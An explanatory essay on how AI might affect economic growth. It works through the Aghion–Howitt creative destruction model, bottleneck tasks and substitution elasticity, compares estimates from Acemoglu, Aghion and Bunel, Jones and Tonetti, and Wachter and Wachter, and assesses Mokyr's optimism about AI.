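Aghion and Howitt (1992), in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction*, describe firms that pay for research in the hope of a temporary monopoly. A firm that succeeds makes a product better than the best existing one, takes over the market and earns monopoly profits until another firm improves on its product. The value of a success therefore depends on how long the monopoly is likely to last:

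value of an innovation = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance of replacement)

Suppose the winner earns $10 million a year, the interest rate is 5%, and there is a 20% chance each year that a rival replaces it. The innovation is then worth $10 million ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or $40 million. Without the risk of replacement, it would be worth $200 million. Firms therefore have less reason to do research now if they expect their rivals to do more research in the future.

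In his Nobel lecture, Aghion (2025), in *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, gives the resulting growth rate in a form equivalent to

growth rate = success rate × ln(step size)

The success rate is the amount of research multiplied by its productivity, and the step size is how much better each new product is than the last. If firms succeed at a rate of 20% a year and each success raises quality by 10%, growth is 0.20 × ln(1.1), or 1.9% a year.

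If AI made research twice as productive and firms did the same amount of it, the success rate would double to 40%. Faster replacement would cut the value of an innovation to about $22 million, but each dollar of research would buy twice the chance of producing one. Research would be slightly more profitable, so firms would do more of it. If profits and the price of research stayed the same, firms would stop adding research when the success rate reached 45% and an innovation was worth half its old value. The table compares this case with one in which established firms block half of all new rivals.

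| Case | Yearly chance of replacement | Value of an innovation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $40 million | 1.9% |
| AI doubles research productivity | 45% | $20 million | 4.3% |
| Established firms block half of new rivals | 10% | $67 million | 1.0% |

The gain in the second row is permanent only because the basic model assumes that improvements never get harder to find, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that they do.

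AI could also discourage research that it does not make cheaper. A drug that costs $30 million to test is worth testing if it will earn $40 million before a better one replaces it. If AI helps rivals replace it sooner, so that it earns only $20 million, and testing still costs $30 million, the firm will abandon the drug. Aghion and Howitt show that growth can even stop. If firms expect a rush of research after the next innovation, they may decide that the innovation would be replaced too soon to be worth making, and without it the rush never comes. Governments could prevent this by subsidizing the research. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes in its prize poster, *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* (2025), that the need for such subsidies varies between markets and over time.

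### Could leading firms block the next ones?

An established firm gains from the slow growth in the last row of the table, where its monopoly is worth $27 million more than at the starting point. It would pay up to that amount for lobbying, lawsuits or the purchase of a dangerous rival. Aghion sees a contradiction because the hope of monopoly profits motivates innovators, but the winners can use those profits to keep others out.

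Schumpeter thought governments should be lenient with monopolies because the prospect of monopoly gives firms a reason to do research. In Brown University's *Q&A with Peter Howitt* (2025), Howitt says his work with Aghion identified an opposing effect that is stronger in many markets. A firm with a close rival innovates to get ahead of it, whereas a secure monopolist can avoid the disruption of innovating. Aghion notes that competition can also discourage firms that are far behind, but Howitt concludes that the United States and other industrialized countries should probably enforce competition law more vigorously.

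Aghion's lecture also covers research on why growth has slowed in recent decades. One explanation is that knowledge began to spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, so followers fell further behind and leaders became harder to displace. If that is right, high access costs would harm growth because fewer firms could use a discovery and the leader would have less reason to make another.

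Aghion has the same worry about AI. Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel laureates discuss creative destruction and the future of growth at SSE* reports that he called AI "a fantastic source of growth" but said it would become a barrier if a few large firms, such as Google and Microsoft, monopolized it and discouraged new entrants. So far, no developer has a secure monopoly on AI models, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Computing power is more concentrated. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that five American companies account for the vast majority of spending on AI infrastructure. A new developer may have to rent computers from a company that also sells a competing model.

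Howitt is less sure what AI will do. On the day of the prize announcement, he said that AI offered "amazing possibilities" but needed regulation because it could destroy jobs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nobel economist warns of AI dangers* (2025). He told Brown University that similar fears about earlier technologies had never come true, because those technologies also raised productivity and created jobs that nobody had foreseen. But in Stockholm he argued that markets would not automatically make technological progress benefit everyone, and called for government, business and universities to work together, as they had in the United States on computing and the internet. His model with Aghion can show how faster research would affect growth, but not how much AI will speed up research.

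### Why bottleneck tasks limit output

In the Aghion–Howitt model, research is a single activity. In practice, both research and production consist of many tasks. AI may speed up some enormously and others hardly at all. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the consequences in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019).

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, every task is essential, and workers can move between tasks. If AI makes half the work ten times as fast, the product takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the same staff can make about 1.8 times as many products. If AI did that half instantly, the product would still take 50 hours and output could only double. The table shows how much output would rise in other cases.

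| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times | no limit |

Even a huge increase in AI's speed adds little once the remaining work takes up most of the time, but extending AI from 90% to 99% of the work raises the limit on the overall speedup tenfold. Likewise, if AI instantly did 90% of the work behind each discovery and people did the rest at their old pace, research could speed up at most tenfold.

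Slow tasks limit output less if firms can replace them with more of the fast ones. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily firms can do this. It is zero in the table, where no task can replace another. At an elasticity of one, firms spend a constant share of their costs on each task, however cheap it becomes. Making half of the work 1,000 times as fast would then raise output about 32-fold (the square root of 1,000) instead of twofold.

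Aghion and his co-authors use poor substitution between tasks to explain why growth has not accelerated despite a long history of automation. When machines take over a task, its cost falls and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with farming. Growth then depends more on the tasks that machines have not improved. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and semiconductors spread. Computers are now widespread, but their prices fell so quickly that information technology still earns only a few percent of American output.

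Jones calls bottleneck tasks *weak links*, and he thinks they can keep people's wages high. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans.

### When would growth still explode?

The limit disappears if machines can do every task in production. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, which grows at the rate

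saving rate × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

If people save 20% of output, each dollar of machines produces $0.50 a year, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows 5% a year. Technology that doubled output per machine would raise growth to 15%, and another doubling would raise it to 35%. Growth would keep accelerating as long as technology improved, even if people still did all the research.

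AI might instead take over all research while people still did part of production. Growth would then explode if returns to research and the contribution of machines to output added up to more than one, which is the condition Erdil and colleagues also use.

If people keep some of the work in both research and production, a growth explosion requires AI's work to be a good substitute for theirs. The elasticity of substitution must be at least one, and if it is exactly one, AI must also do a large enough share of the work. If it is below one, any fixed share of essential work left to people prevents an explosion. Even full automation may not remove some natural limits, such as the time a crop takes to grow.

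The disagreement is therefore largely about whether some essential work will stay hard to automate. Redesigning the work can remove a bottleneck, as when Manchester's machine tools replaced much of the skilled hand-shaping of parts. AI researchers could also concentrate on whichever task is holding up the others. But removing one bottleneck often exposes another, and nobody can measure the elasticity for tasks that AI has not yet taken over.

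In Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model, automation leads to new ideas, which allow more automation, while weak links slow the process. In their main simulation, output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060, but growth later becomes much faster. Jones concludes that growth could "explode", but slowly. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

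The slow start depends on the historical data Jones and Tonetti used to set the model's values. Earlier machines took over tasks gradually, partly because each new task needed a new machine. If one AI system can learn thousands of tasks, the past pace of automation could be a poor guide. The model would still help explain how bottlenecks hold back output, but the dates it predicts would be too late.

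### Why do economists' estimates differ so much?

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the economics prize in 2024, published one of that year's lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used the share-times-saving rule that Crafts applied to steam. He estimated that about 20% of work was exposed to AI, that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, and that costs would fall by about 14% on the tasks affected. Multiplying the three gives a total factor productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year.

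Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth* (2024) by estimating AI's effect in two ways. They first assumed that AI would raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. That would add 1.3 percentage points a year if AI matched electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it matched computers in the United States around 2000. They then repeated Acemoglu's calculation using their own reading of the evidence for each input, and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68.

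The lowest figure in that range matches Acemoglu's. The result is the product of three inputs, so fairly modest disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the total. Doubling all three would raise Acemoglu's total from 0.7% to about 5%.

Wachter and Wachter start from what companies invest. They expect the five largest investors, which spent $155 billion in 2022, to spend about $2.45 trillion between 2024 and 2027. They calculate that this spending makes sense only if the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive. Since the sector produced about 3% of American output beforehand, this would eventually raise total output by about 5%.

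They then suppose a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030. One more boom would bring the total gain to about 20%, and two would bring it to 58%. The 50% figure represents maximum uncertainty and isn't based on evidence about AI research.

Wachter and Wachter derive their long-run figure of about 7% a year from share prices. American companies pay dividends equal to about 1% of the value of their shares. If investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter use this as the expected growth rate of the AI sector after 2030, so the whole economy would grow that fast only once AI made up nearly all of it.

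The first three estimates in the table are gains in productivity and the others are gains in output, so the two groups are not exactly comparable.

| Estimate | Basis | Extra growth from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Savings on existing tasks | 0.7% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same method, different inputs | 0.7% to 13% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | Electricity and computers | 8% to 14% over ten years |
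| Jones and Tonetti | Past automation | 4% by 2040 |
| Wachter and Wachter | Company investment | 5% to 58% by 2030 |
| Wachter and Wachter | Share prices | About 7% a year in the AI sector after 2030 |

Acemoglu's estimate is low partly because it leaves out new products and discoveries made with AI, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. If Mokyr is right, those are the most important effects of a technology that speeds up research. Some of Acemoglu's inputs also came from studies of early AI systems, which could do much less than the agents of 2026.

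Aghion and Bunel include such effects when they compare AI with earlier waves, because they start from the whole rise in productivity growth. But they use periods when electricity and computers were already having large effects. Their comparison therefore assumes that the decade of AI's largest effects will come early, although steam took more than a century to reach that stage.

The estimate of 7% is the weakest of the group. It would fall to 5% if investors required a return of 6% instead of 8%. Share buybacks also make dividends per share grow even if total profits do not. And 7% is an average that depends on rare booms. Wachter and Wachter put the chance of a boom after 2030 at 4% a year, so there is a 44% chance of none over twenty years. They note that 80 years at the average rate would multiply the sector's productivity 194-fold, whereas British income per person rose about 1.7-fold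 during the 80 years to 1840.

Wachter and Wachter's near-term estimates also assume that companies are investing sensibly. They acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, or that each company may be building enough capacity to win a market that only one can win. If the boom does not come, they write, this investment will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

### Mokyr's optimism and his worries

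Mokyr also suspects that AI investment is a bubble. In Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, from November 2026, he says the amounts invested worry him a great deal, but bubbles of this kind are not abnormal. Investors can build too much of something useful. Wachter and Wachter point out that American railway companies eventually abandoned about 63% of their track, mostly because of cars and highways, but income per person had nearly tripled during the railway era.

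Mokyr is hopeful about AI mainly because of its use in research. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he lists instruments that led to waves of discovery. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope of 1830 removed distortions that had blurred the view of cells and bacteria, and X-ray crystallography has contributed to more than 20 Nobel prizes. Mokyr calls AI "a fabulous RA" (research assistant) and cites, among other examples, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures.

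Mokyr also told Chicago Booth Review that accessible knowledge is easier to recombine, so even an AI system that only found and combined old ideas could be valuable.

He denies that technology must run into diminishing returns. He argues that growth from trade, investment and better institutions eventually slows because each further improvement brings a smaller gain. Technology can escape this, he says in the published lecture, quoted by Conversable Economist, because advancing science "provides ladders to reach higher and higher into the tree". He sees no evidence in the historical record that people will ever run out of ideas.

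His forecast for the economy is more modest. In Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), he compares predicting AI's effects to asking Thomas Newcomen how the steam engine would change the world. He does not expect AI to create abundance, and he would be "quite happy" if it kept living standards from falling as populations age and the climate changes. He worries more about a shortage of workers than of jobs.

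Mokyr mainly fears that institutions will fail. In his lecture, he names four conditions for innovation: rewards for talented people, open competition between ideas, freedom to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too weak. He thinks populism, hostility to immigrants, economic nationalism and misinformation threaten these conditions. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*, he adds that past technological change was slow enough for institutions to adjust, but they will fall behind if change is very quick.

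### Does his theory justify the optimism?

Mokyr's history gives good reason to expect that better scientific tools will lead to useful inventions, but much less guidance on how many there will be or how fast they will raise output. In his lecture, he says only that the feedback between science and technology "possibly diverges", meaning that it may continue without settling down. Two and a half centuries of progress are also only one long success, which followed many episodes of progress that ended.

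New ideas can become more expensive to find even if they never run out. Mokyr's own slides include Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years after 1950. His ladders could offset this, but only if they get taller faster than the remaining fruit gets harder to reach. The steady 2% growth in Jones's data suggests that the two have roughly kept pace.

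Mokyr has another explanation for the lack of acceleration. He told Aventine that economic statistics miss much of the value of services such as WhatsApp and GPS, which cost users little or nothing. That is surely true to some extent, but to hide one percentage point of growth a year for twenty years, the missing value would have to reach about 22% of measured output, or roughly $20,000 a year for every American.

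The comparison with scientific instruments is also incomplete. Lister's microscope showed things nobody had seen clearly before, whereas AI mostly finds patterns in data already collected. AI will be more like a microscope where it helps design new instruments or run new experiments. A predicted crystal structure adds to useful knowledge only if it is right, and to output only after someone has made the material and found a use for it.

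Mokyr's worry about institutions follows more directly from his theory than his optimism does. In his explanation of Cardwell's law, progress already depends on politics and on inventors' freedom to leave. An AI system doesn't need to emigrate to do research, but a government can restrict the computers it runs on or forbid firms to use its results.

Mokyr's advice on speed is harder to reconcile with this worry, because faster change gives institutions less time to adapt. According to Chicago Booth Review, he thinks we should respond to a likely reckoning over AI investment by moving faster, since ageing and climate change are urgent problems. He could answer that some uses of AI, such as designing better batteries, require little institutional change, while others, such as replacing large numbers of workers, require a great deal. But his theory does not show how to speed up the first kind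 without also speeding up the second.
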